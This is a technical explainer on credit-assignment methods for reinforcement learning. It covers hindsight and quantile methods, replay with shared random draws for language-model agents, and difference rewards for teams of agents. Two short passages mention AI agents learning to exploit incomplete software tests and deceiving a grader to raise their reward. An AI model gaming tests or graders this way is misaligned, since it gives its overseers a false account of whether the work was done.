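The ratio works for Alice when the final state records only that there was a goal. If the state also records who scored, the hindsight probability of a shot is 1, because every goal by Alice follows a shot. The ratio is then 2 and the lucky shot earns a credit of +1, which is the error the method was meant to remove.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug et al., 2023) showed that hindsight credit assignment (HCA) gives the same updates as REINFORCE without a baseline if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, because any later state then reveals the earlier actions. A language-model agent whose state is its full transcript meets this condition, since the transcript contains all the agent's actions.

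In the example with the key and the apples, the false credit arises because the agent's state records whether it has the key. Suppose the agent picks up the key half the time and later collects an apple worth 10. If it has the key, it must have picked it up, so the ratio is 2 and picking up the key earns +10, even though the key had no effect on the apple. If it doesn't have the key, picking up the key gets −10 for the same apple. These credits cancel on average, but they add noise that hides the small signal from the door.

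Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), the remedy proposed by Meulemans and colleagues, conditions on the reward $r$ instead of the state in which it arrived. The contribution of action $a$ is

$$w(s, a, r) = \frac{p(a \mid s, r)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

and its credit is the sum of later rewards, each multiplied by its $w$. Apples worth 10 are equally common with and without the key, so $w$ is 0 and they earn it nothing. Only an agent with the key receives the door's reward, so there $w$ is 1. In a simplified setting with one decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues proved that the less an outcome description reveals about earlier actions, the lower the variance, provided it still determines the reward. The reward itself is the best choice by this measure.

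COCOA was tested on a one-dimensional version of Key-to-Door. With exact contributions and a distance of 100 between key and door, it solved the task almost immediately, while HCA did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also beat the other methods when it had to learn the contributions. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the distance grew, while the performance of the other methods fell.

Conditioning on the reward worked less well when the researchers gave the treasure behind the door the same value as one kind of apple, because the method could no longer distinguish them. A variant that learned features of the rewarding object avoided this problem. Rewards that vary continuously can cause the opposite problem, because each state may have a unique reward, which then reveals as much about earlier actions as the state itself.

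COCOA (Counterfactual Contribution Analysis) is an interventional method, despite its name. It compares how likely a reward is after one action with how likely it is under the usual policy, averaged over luck. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold one episode's luck fixed, which a counterfactual comparison would require.

### The noise in immediate rewards

COCOA applies its contributions only to rewards that arrive after the current step. It still credits the immediate reward the old way, multiplying it by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can undo much of the benefit.

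In the researchers' Umbrella problem, an episode lasts 50 steps and only the first action matters. The last step gives a reward of +0.02 if that action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. Every earlier step gives a reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at random. COCOA credits each random reward to whatever the agent did at that step. The sum of these random rewards over an episode has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while choosing the right first action instead of the wrong one adds only 0.04. COCOA therefore learned slowly even with perfect hindsight probabilities.

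Their alternative, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), treats the immediate reward like the others. The update at step $t$ is

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s_t, R_{t+k})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}\, R_{t+k}$$

where $h_k$ is the probability of the action given the reward $k$ steps later. The change from COCOA is that the inner sum starts at $k = 0$ instead of 1. A random payment says nothing about the action, so its ratio is 1 for every action and its contributions cancel.

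Ramesh and colleagues illustrated the effect with two actions whose rewards averaged −0.5 and +0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. When the policy chose each action half the time, the variance of the update was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. They proved that, with perfect hindsight, R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems or in tasks that give a reward only at the end. In other tasks, COCOA can have the lower variance because the noise in its immediate-reward term sometimes offsets noise from later rewards. In the Umbrella problem, R-HCA also learned fastest when it had to learn the hindsight probabilities during training.

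### Luck as a rank

One can also measure luck without describing what caused it. Mesnard, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Quantile Credit Assignment*, used the rank of a return among all the returns that the same action could have produced. If a return beats 75% of them, the luck level is 0.75. The baseline is the return that the policy's actions would give on average at that luck level:

$$\hat\tau = F_{s,a}(G), \qquad \text{baseline} = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, F^{-1}_{s,a'}(\hat\tau)$$

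$F_{s,a}(G)$ is the probability that action $a$ gives a return of at most $G$, and $F^{-1}$ converts a luck level back into a return.

Suppose the drive home takes between 40 and 60 minutes on Sepulveda Boulevard and between 20 and 60 on the freeway, with all times in each range equally likely. A driver who picks each road half the time takes Sepulveda and gets home in 45 minutes. The average over both roads is also 45, so the ordinary credit is zero. But 45 minutes is faster than 75% of drives on Sepulveda. With equal luck, the freeway would have taken 30 minutes. The baseline is the average of these two times, 37.5 minutes, so choosing Sepulveda gets a credit of −7.5.

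This calculation assumes that a good evening on one road would have been equally good on the other, which is reasonable for rain but not for an accident on the freeway. The average update is correct even when this assumption fails, because the luck level is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 whichever action the agent chose. But the credit for a single evening is a true counterfactual only if the assumption holds.

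The method's main weakness is that it needs accurate return distributions. Inaccurate quantiles can bias the update, whereas an inaccurate ordinary baseline only adds noise. The basic version estimates luck only from the return. A hindsight version, HQCA, trains another network to predict the luck level from the rest of the episode, such as the evening's weather. HQCA needs no independence loss because the luck levels it learns to predict are already independent of the action.

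The experiments favoured different methods:

- In a high-variance Key-to-Door task, HQCA matched CCA, with less variation between runs and little tuning.
- When the agent received random rewards at every step between the key and the door, CCA failed to learn to open the door, while both quantile methods succeeded. An agent that learned return distributions but used an ordinary baseline also succeeded, so better credit was only part of the reason.
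- When the agent saw the noise in its reward only after choosing, CCA and HQCA solved the task. The basic quantile method did only slightly better than the ordinary policy gradient.

### Splitting the return step by step

The skill and luck decomposition of Pan and Schölkopf conditions on the state that follows each action. Nature's contribution at a step is the difference between the value of the state that actually followed and the average value of the states that could have followed:

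$$B(s, a, s') = V(s') - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s') \mid s, a\bigr]$$

The return is then $G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \bigl[A(s_t, a_t) + \gamma B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\bigr]$. For Alice's lucky goal, this gives 1 = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.8. The shot's advantage is −0.2 whether or not it goes in, and only the luck term changes with the outcome.

Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation finds $V$, $A$ and $B$ together by fitting this equation to recorded episodes. To separate skill from luck, it requires $A$ to average to zero over the policy's actions and $B$ to average to zero over the states that could follow each action. The episodes can come from a different policy, as long as that policy tries every action often enough. But the theory assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant, so the method would not correct the engine log, where fragility was not recorded.

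Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on five simplified Atari games. In games without randomness, leaving out $B$ made no difference because there was no luck to account for. In random games, leaving it out lowered the scores, and leaving out $A$ as well lowered them further. The constraint on $B$ is difficult to satisfy because it requires the probability of each next state. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had to learn a model of the game, which added computation and settings to tune.

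### One lucky goal, six different credits

All these methods can give the correct average update for Alice, yet they disagree about the goal she scored when the goalkeeper stumbled:

| Method | What it conditions on | Credit for the lucky shot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | State before the shot | +0.6 |
| CCA | Summary showing that the goalkeeper was off balance | 0 |
| HCA with states | Final state that records who scored | +1 |
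| HCA with returns | Return of 1 | −1 |
| R-HCA | Reward of 1 | −0.5 |
| Quantile credit assignment | Luck level of the return | 0 |
| Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation | State before the shot and state after it | −0.2 |

A pass would also have led to a goal, so the counterfactual credit is 0. Only CCA and the quantile method give that answer here, because the summary and the ranking happen to capture the right luck. The other figures are useful for training but don't show whether this shot made a difference. Updates that are right on average aren't enough to explain or audit a single episode.

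### When hindsight is worth the trouble

Ramesh and colleagues varied delay and noise separately in a game where the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, and random rewards arrive until the fruit lands. With large random rewards and a paddle that froze after 4 of about 40 steps, the actor-critic failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. When the paddle worked until the end, the actor-critic became competitive. With smaller random rewards, the actor-critic was the best method for nearly every freezing time.

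Hindsight methods did worst in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent gets frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and contact with the ground. The actor-critic learned faster and scored higher than all the hindsight methods, by a wide margin. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that so many factors affect each reward that the model cannot identify the action responsible. The hindsight probabilities also change whenever the policy does, so the model must keep learning from fresh episodes.

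These results suggest using hindsight when important actions come long before their consequences and a lot of unrelated reward arrives in between. Even then, the method depends on an accurate hindsight model, as Ramesh and colleagues point out. Developers who can rerun an episode with the same random draws can instead change one action and measure the difference directly.

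## Replaying an episode with one decision changed

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by sending queries to a search engine. When the final answer is correct, GRPO rewards a wasted query as much as a useful one. Surio and colleagues audited a small search agent and found that GRPO's credit had the wrong sign for 31.8% of the decisions that raised or lowered the chance of success by at least five percentage points.

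Replay estimates a decision's credit by experiment:

1. Return to the point just before the decision.
2. Take a different action, which serves as the reference action.
3. Let the agent continue to the end.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one.

The "vine" variant of TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm from 2015, worked in a similar way. According to *Look Back* (2026), it compared actions from the same saved state using the same random draws, which required a simulator that could return to that state. Few simulators could do this. Returning to an earlier state is easy with a language model that reasons without tools, because its state is the text so far, so developers can re-enter part of an answer and let the model continue.

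### Averaging many continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this property to give each step of a mathematical solution its own credit. Their method runs $K$ fresh continuations from just before the step and $K$ from just after it, then compares the average scores:

$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

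Here $R_k$ is 1 if continuation $k$ reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The default $K$ is 9. If three of the nine continuations that start before the step succeed, and six of the nine that start after it succeed, the step's reward is 6/9 − 3/9 = +0.33. This estimates the step's advantage, since the continuations from before the step show how the policy performs on average.

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. When continuations succeed half the time, the difference between two averages of nine continuations each has a standard error of 0.24, so one estimate can't reliably detect a step that changes the chance of success by 0.1.

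VinePPO replaced the value network (the learned baseline) in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the network's predictions against averages of 256 continuations. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

The extra continuations made each round of training up to five times slower for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. But the models learned more from each round. The smaller one matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in about two thirds.

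### Restarting where an attempt went wrong

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so replaying every step spends a lot of computation on steps that matter little. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of choosing where to restart.

For each problem, the model makes four attempts from the beginning and four more from a point inside a failed attempt. Training compares scores within each group of four. For the second group, it updates the model using only the text written after the restart, because all four continuations share everything before it. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts at a random step. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model is given its failed attempt as a numbered list of steps and identifies the first wrong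 one, and the new attempts restart just before that step.

If only a share $p$ of the agent's states offer a much better action, then in theory, knowing exactly which states those are reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of $1/p^2$. For example, if one state in five offers a much better action, the factor is 25.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 400 olympiad problems, then tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. RRPO did about as well as GRPO. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo, although some of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On coding problems, SRPO learned two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right place to restart, rather than from restarting itself.

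The model did not always locate its own mistakes correctly. About half of its restart points came at or before the first error identified by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. From those points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after the error and so kept it.

Both methods credit everything written after the restart as one block. They narrow down where a solution went wrong, but they don't isolate the effect of a single decision.

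### One decision, one alternative

Agents that use tools change things outside their own text, so replay has to restore those too. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that fix software bugs. Its method, CRR, picks up to four decisions per episode, favouring those where the model was uncertain or changed a file. For each one, it restores the files, samples a different action and lets the agent finish. The difference between the two final scores replaces the usual credit for that decision.

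CRR never picks the original action as its own reference. If the alternatives appear in proportion to their probabilities under the policy, the average credit is therefore the advantage divided by $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$. For Alice, who shoots half the time, this doubles the credit. An action the policy takes 90% of the time would get ten times its advantage. The sign stays correct, but the method exaggerates the credit of actions the policy already favours. CRR limits this by skipping decisions where the model was nearly certain.

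On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, CRR raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 36.4% with GRPO to 41.7%. Replay increased the computation from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, but GRPO reached only 36.7% when run for as long as CRR. In a shorter experiment, the advantage disappeared when replay required four times as much computation.

Another way to use the same replays is to train the agent on the alternative whenever it scores higher. With equal computation, this approach reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for CRR, which uses the replays to measure credit, and 33.3% for GRPO.

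CRR leaves one source of luck, because the model still samples its later words independently in each branch. A harmless query can look essential because the agent happened to give up early in the replay. Extra replays give a better estimate of what usually follows the alternative, but the original episode still contributes only a single lucky or unlucky result.

### Reusing the same luck

The remedy is common random numbers, an old technique from simulation research that uses the same random draws in both branches so that they differ only through the changed decision. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), the variance of the credit was 934 times larger with independent draws than with shared draws.

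In October 2026, Surio and colleagues applied the idea to language-model training with a method called TWICE. It relies on sampling from the model's next-token probabilities in a particular way, which is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and choose the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this procedure chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

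Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. Adding each random number to the log of its token's probability gives −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 and −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02, so the second token wins. In the replay, an earlier change has shifted the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35. With the same random numbers, the totals are −0.23 and −0.15, and the second token wins again. Over many draws, the original run and the replay would choose the same token 95% of the time if they shared random numbers, compared with 53% if they drew them independently.

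The branches also have to use the same noise for corresponding words, even when the changed turn is longer or shorter than the original. TWICE labels each random draw by episode, turn, line and position within the line, so a longer query in turn 2 doesn't change the noise for turn 3. With one continuous stream of random numbers instead, any change in length shifted all the later draws, and the final score fell by 1.1 points.

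One training step works as follows:

1. The agent makes five attempts at each question using labelled noise.
2. TWICE chooses which decisions to replay. It favours those where a replay is cheap and likely to change the result.
3. The policy draws an alternative for the chosen turn using fresh noise, and the search engine responds to it. If the alternative is identical to the original, the credit is zero and the replay stops there.
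4. The agent continues from the alternative, using the original noise for every later turn. This second version of the episode is called the twin.
5. The original score $U$ minus the twin's score $U'$ gives the paired difference $D_t$.
6. The policy is updated on the original episode only.

The credit for every token in turn $t$ is, leaving aside a shortcut for twins that retrieve the same documents,

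$$A_t = \frac{U - \bar U}{s} + \frac{D_t}{q_t\,\hat\sigma}$$

The first term is GRPO's credit for the whole episode, where $\bar U$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. In the second term, $q_t$ is the probability that TWICE chooses this turn for replay. Dividing by $q_t$ makes up for similar turns that were not chosen. The constant $\hat\sigma$ puts the paired differences on a common scale. Turns without a replay get only the first term.

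A wasted query in a lucky episode has a paired difference of zero, but it still gets some reward because the first term is positive. TWICE gives extra credit to the queries that mattered without taking away the credit that every turn shares. Removing the first term lowered the average test score by one point, because that term is the only training signal for turns that TWICE doesn't replay.

Because the developers generate the noise, they can reuse it without inferring it from the episode. But the labels on the draws determine what counts as the same luck, so different labels could change the credit in a single episode, although the average credit would stay correct.

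### How much noise the twins remove

Let $D^{\text{ind}}$ be the difference between the two scores when the branches use independent noise. Surio and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = (1 - \rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(D^{\text{ind}}), \qquad \rho = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U, U')}{\mathrm{Var}(D^{\text{ind}})}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how strongly the twins' scores are correlated. At 0, shared noise makes no difference. At 1, all the noise disappears.

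Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time after the query it sent and 50% of the time after the alternative. The correct credit against that alternative is +0.1. The table compares independent noise with shared noise at a correlation of 0.57, the average that Surio and colleagues measured:

| Result | Credit | Independent noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches succeed | 0 | 30% | 44% |
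| Only the original succeeds | +1 | 30% | 16% |
| Only the alternative succeeds | −1 | 20% | 6% |
| Both branches fail | 0 | 20% | 34% |

The average credit is +0.1 in both columns, but the variance falls from 0.49 to 0.49 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.21. The average equals 1.96 standard errors with about 190 independent pairs or about 80 pairs of twins.

Twins help more when the effect is smaller. If the query raised the chance of success by only 0.05, the independent method would need about 760 pairs, four times as many as before. Twins' outcomes differ less often when a decision matters less. If both kinds of disagreement halved, to 8% and 3%, about 165 pairs of twins would be enough, twice as many as before.

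A single twin pair is no better at identifying the sign, however. If a coin toss settled every tie, the credit would have the right sign 55% of the time in either column. Twins help because a tie leaves the policy unchanged while a false −1 pushes it the wrong way, and because the rare disagreements become informative as they accumulate. A simulation by Surio and colleagues showed the same pattern. One pair gave the right sign 56% of the time with shared noise and 57% without it, but 16 pairs gave the right sign 89% of the time with shared noise and 76% without it.

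### What TWICE achieved

Surio and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks. AT²PO, the strongest competitor, compares branches that share the same beginning:

| Method | 3B model | 7B model | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
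| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
| CRR | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2 |
| AT²PO | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0 |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

Extra computation explains little of the gain over GRPO, since doubling the number of attempts added only 0.7 points. Giving TWICE independent noise while keeping its rule for choosing decisions reduced the 3B model's score to 41.2%, so shared noise accounts for 1.5 of the 2.4 points between TWICE and CRR. The comparison with AT²PO is closer, because AT²PO needs no extra tokens. Limited to 20% more tokens than GRPO, TWICE scored 40.9%, about the same as AT²PO.

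The researchers also compared each method's credit with an estimate of the true advantage based on 128 continuations per decision. Among decisions that mattered, the credit had the wrong sign in 21.7% of cases for CRR and 6.9% for TWICE. Part of that difference comes from ties, which don't count as wrong. But TWICE's credit also correlated more strongly with the estimated advantage than VinePPO's did (0.72 compared with 0.51).

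In one episode, the agent had to find which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. It looked up each in turn and answered correctly. A twin with a different first query also succeeded, so the original query earned 0. Under CRR, it had earned +1 because the independent replay stopped early and failed. A twin that skipped the second search gave the wrong answer, so the second search earned +1.

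Training with TWICE also made the agent less likely to answer too soon. On questions that require several searches, failures from answering while evidence was missing and searches were still available fell from 19.0 to 8.8 per 100 questions.

If only the final answer counts, a search that doesn't change it gets no credit, so training doesn't discourage unnecessary searches. When the researchers subtracted five points from the score for each search, skipping a useless one scored higher. The agent then made 1.92 searches per question, compared with 2.41 under GRPO, and its answers were more accurate.

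### When an episode can be replayed

A replay isolates one decision only if the tools and the grader return the same output for the same input. A search engine over a fixed set of documents does this, and so does code running in a closed environment. A live web search may not, but developers can store each result and return it whenever the same query comes up again during a training step.

Random tool results weaken the method without biasing it. When the researchers replaced each retrieved passage with a random one 30% of the time, the correlation between twins fell from 0.57 to 0.36 and TWICE's score fell from 42.7% to 40.8%, still 1.7 points above CRR. Longer episodes also weaken the correlation, because small differences between branches build up. Raising the limit from four searches to eight reduced the correlation to 0.50. Surio and colleagues did not test agents that make dozens of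 tool calls.

Restoring an episode exactly is difficult. Zhang notes that re-entering the same text doesn't recover the model's exact internal state, and that neither re-entering the text nor recovering that state restores the outside environment. The survey recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to measure how much they differ, and it sets out formal conditions under which replay identifies an action's credit.

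Even an exact replay gives full credit to a trick that passes incomplete software tests without fixing the bug. Li and colleagues warn that agents trained against such tests can learn to exploit them, and recommend making the tests harder to exploit.

### Hiding a passage instead of replaying it

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, proposed a cheaper test that generates no new text. It takes a finished solution, replaces one passage with meaningless padding and measures how much less likely the model now considers the answer it gave:

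$$I(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r) - \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning, $r_{-s}$ is $r$ with passage $s$ hidden, and $a$ is the model's own final answer, whether right or wrong. If hiding a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage's importance is log 4, or about 1.39. The method rescales importance to weights between 0.5 and 4 and multiplies each token's usual credit by its weight.

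The measurement is causal in the narrow sense that it captures how changing the model's input affects its output. But it doesn't show what would have happened if the model had reasoned differently at that point, because everything written after the hidden passage stays in place, including any later sentence that repeats its result. In one solution, the step that calculated a sixth of 36 dishes scored about eight times as high as the subtraction that produced the final answer of 28. The next line repeated the 28, so the model could probably still read the answer with the subtraction hidden.

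Khandoga and colleagues also acknowledge that models don't normally see padding in the middle of a text. A fall in the answer's probability may therefore partly reflect the unusual input rather than the missing information. Longer passages tended to score higher, perhaps because they leave more padding behind, although they also usually contain more reasoning.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method improved three small models' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, and training took 32% to 74% longer. Only one of the three gains was statistically significant at the end of training. Reversing the weights made all three models worse than ordinary training, which suggests that the scores contain useful information. That information may not be causal, because a rule that simply favoured long calculations might also have helped, and the researchers didn't test one.

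The method did not help on programming problems, where its best result was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training. It used rules to find passages containing arithmetic, and a program's success often depends on many parts being correct at once.

The method's weights are also always positive, so they can't correct credit that has the wrong sign. A mistake in a lucky solution still becomes more likely, and if the answer depended on that mistake, the method reinforces it more strongly than ordinary training would. A replay could give the same mistake negative credit if other choices at that step usually led to better results.

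## Difference rewards for teams of agents

When several agents work together, training often gives them all the same reward. If the team wins while one agent stands idle, every agent's actions become more likely, including standing idle. For each agent, its teammates' actions are a source of luck, and the noise they add to its reward grows with the size of the team.

Suppose each agent makes a good choice half the time, and every good choice adds 1 to the team's score. In a team of 20, the teammates' choices give the score a standard deviation of about 2.2. The calculation that gave 770 trials for a ratio of 10 now gives about 37 trials of each choice for an agent to detect its own effect. In a team of 100, the agent needs about 190.

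Developers could instead write a separate reward for each agent, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that such rewards often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the team. For example, a footballer rewarded only for scoring has no reason to pass.

### The difference reward

The difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward it would have had without one agent's action. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called a reward of this kind the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which an angel shows a man the world as if he had never been born. For agent $i$, it is

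$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward, $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ are its teammates' actions, and $c_i$ is the reference action, often doing nothing. If the reference action is doing nothing, the two terms are equal for an idle agent, so it gets zero whether the team wins or loses. In the team of 20, a good choice earns 1 and a bad one 0 regardless of what the others do, so one trial of each is enough to tell them apart.

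An agent that raises its own difference reward also raises the team's reward. To prove this, hold the teammates' actions fixed and let the agent switch from action $a$ to action $a'$:

$$\begin{aligned} D_i(a') - D_i(a) &= [G(a', a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})] - [G(a, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})] \\ &= G(a', a_{-i}) - G(a, a_{-i}) \end{aligned}$$

The reference term cancels, so both rewards change by the same amount. This works for any reference action, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes. The shared reward is also aligned with the team's interests, since it is the team's reward. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* identifies the advantage of the difference reward: the subtraction removes some of the noise from other agents.

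The proof covers only cases where one agent changes its action at a time. For example, two robots might be waiting on either side of a narrow door. The team earns 1 if one robot goes through, 0 if both wait and −1 if they collide. While both are waiting, each would earn a difference reward of +1 by going, but if both go, they collide. Agents that duplicate each other's work can also each get zero credit, a problem that Shapley values address.

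The proof also covers only the observed reward, so an agent that deceives the grader raises its difference reward by as much as it raises the team's score.

### An early use in air traffic

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested difference rewards in a simulator of US air traffic. Each agent controlled a point on the map that flights pass over, and set how far apart the approaching planes had to fly. Wider spacing reduced congestion further along the route but delayed the planes behind. The team's shared reward penalised congestion and delay. Agents trained on difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents trained on the shared reward.

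The drawback was the cost of the reference term, because the simulator had to run once more for each agent. With 20 agents, one episode took 21 runs. The table shows the results for a test with 300 planes and two congested areas, where scores closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Episodes | Simulator runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
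| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |

The exact difference reward beat the shared one even with the same number of runs, which gave it far fewer episodes. The estimated difference reward did better still with the same amount of computation. Each agent recorded the average traffic that followed each of its actions and used these averages to estimate what traffic would have been without its choice. It then recalculated only the penalties, which took microseconds. In a later study, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents delay departures and reroute planes. Difference rewards then reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with the shared reward.

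### COMA: a critic instead of a simulator

Foerster and colleagues could not replay moments of the video game StarCraft, where they trained a separate agent to control each unit in small battles. Their method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), replaces the extra simulation with a critic, a network that predicts the team's return from the state and every agent's action. An agent's credit is

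$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q\bigl(s, (a'_i, a_{-i})\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the critic's prediction and $h_i$ is what the agent has seen and done so far. The sum is the average prediction over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to choose each one, with its teammates' actions held fixed.

Suppose a unit can attack, move or wait, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Given its teammates' actions, the critic predicts returns of 10, 6 and 2. The weighted average is 7, so attacking gets a credit of +3, moving −1 and waiting −5.

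Because the reference is the policy's average behaviour, nobody has to choose a reference action by hand. Subtracting this term, like subtracting an ordinary baseline, leaves the average update unchanged. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information about the whole battlefield. Once trained, each agent acts on what it can see.

Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a version that subtracted the average over all the agents' actions instead of just one agent's. COMA won more often in all four kinds of battle, by 4 to 10 percentage points. With five marines on each side, COMA won 81% of the time and the other version won 71%.

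A critic also has to be accurate about actions the agent rarely takes, since they enter the average too. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, found that this can be a serious weakness. In a task where five or eight agents chased a moving target, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the shared reward. Exact difference rewards, calculated from the known reward formula, did much better. A network that learned to predict each step's reward did almost as well, because predicting one step's reward is easier than predicting the whole return, as a critic must. In a second task, where agents spread out over several landmarks, the reward network also fell behind as the team grew, and its predictions for rarely tried actions became less accurate.

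### Eight agents against a wildfire

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Alireza Moghaddasi, November 2026) introduces FLARE, a simulated wildfire that allows direct comparison of learned credit with replayed credit. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads randomly over a grid of 64 by 64 cells. At each of up to 100 steps, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a move and a firefighting action. The burn score is the average burning time per cell, with each cell's time capped, so lower is better.

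To calculate an agent's difference reward, the simulator replays one step without that agent's firefighting but with the same random draws. The reward is the amount of burning the agent prevented in that step. Moving brings no immediate reward. But the training algorithm, a version of PPO for teams, adds later rewards to each action's return, so an agent still gets credit for travelling to a fire it later fights.

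Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each of four signals, starting from different random seeds, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires:

| Signal | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | A fixed amount for each cell it treats in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Replayed difference reward | The burning it prevented in that step | 20.9% |
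| COMA-style critic | The predicted return of its action minus the average over its actions | 27.0% |

The team trained on difference rewards had the lowest score for every seed. The local reward also gave each agent its own feedback, but achieved only a third of the improvement. It rewards work near the fire even if that work prevents no burning or repeats what a teammate is doing.

Difference rewards kept their advantage when the rules changed so that ground crews had to refill their water and could start firebreaks from burned ground. The scores were 11.3% with difference rewards, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the shared reward. But in tests under an earlier set of rules, a hand-written strategy that used information about the whole fire beat the trained teams in two of five scenarios, one with several fires at once and the other with extra aircraft.

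The critic did poorly partly because the policy stopped learning in four of the eight runs. Its raw scores for the actions had moved outside a fixed range, beyond which updates had no effect. But removing this limit didn't help: the critic's teams scored 27.3% and, for every seed, did worse than teams trained on the shared reward. When the critic also trained on replayed one-step outcomes of actions the agents hadn't taken, its teams scored 26.9%, still no better than with the shared reward.

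### How a critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong

To check the credit that four of the critics assigned, Moghaddasi replayed each agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode. The critics predicted the team's return well ($R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.95), but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large when measured against 16 replays per action, and 20 to 42 times too large against 64. The second range is higher because noise in the replays inflates the measured credit, and more replays reduce that noise.

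The figures for one critic show how both results can be true:

| Quantity | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Variation in the team's return between moments | 0.055 |
| Error in the critic's predicted return | 0.012 |
| Error in the critic's credit for an action | 0.0013 |
| Credit measured by replay | 0.00014 |

The first figure follows from the critic's $R^2$ and prediction error. An error of 0.012 is small compared with the variation in returns, so $R^2$ is high, but the error is about 80 times the effect of a typical action. Much of the error is the same for all of an agent's actions, so it cancels in the difference between two predictions. The remaining error is still nine times the effect that the difference is supposed to measure.

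Training also does little to correct this. At each moment, the critic learns only the outcome of the action the agent took. Suppose the agent would have chosen another action with probability 0.3, and the critic's prediction for that action is 0.1 too low. The credit for the action taken is then 0.03 too high, but the critic's error on the recorded outcome is unchanged. The critic can learn about the other action only from similar moments in which some agent chose it.

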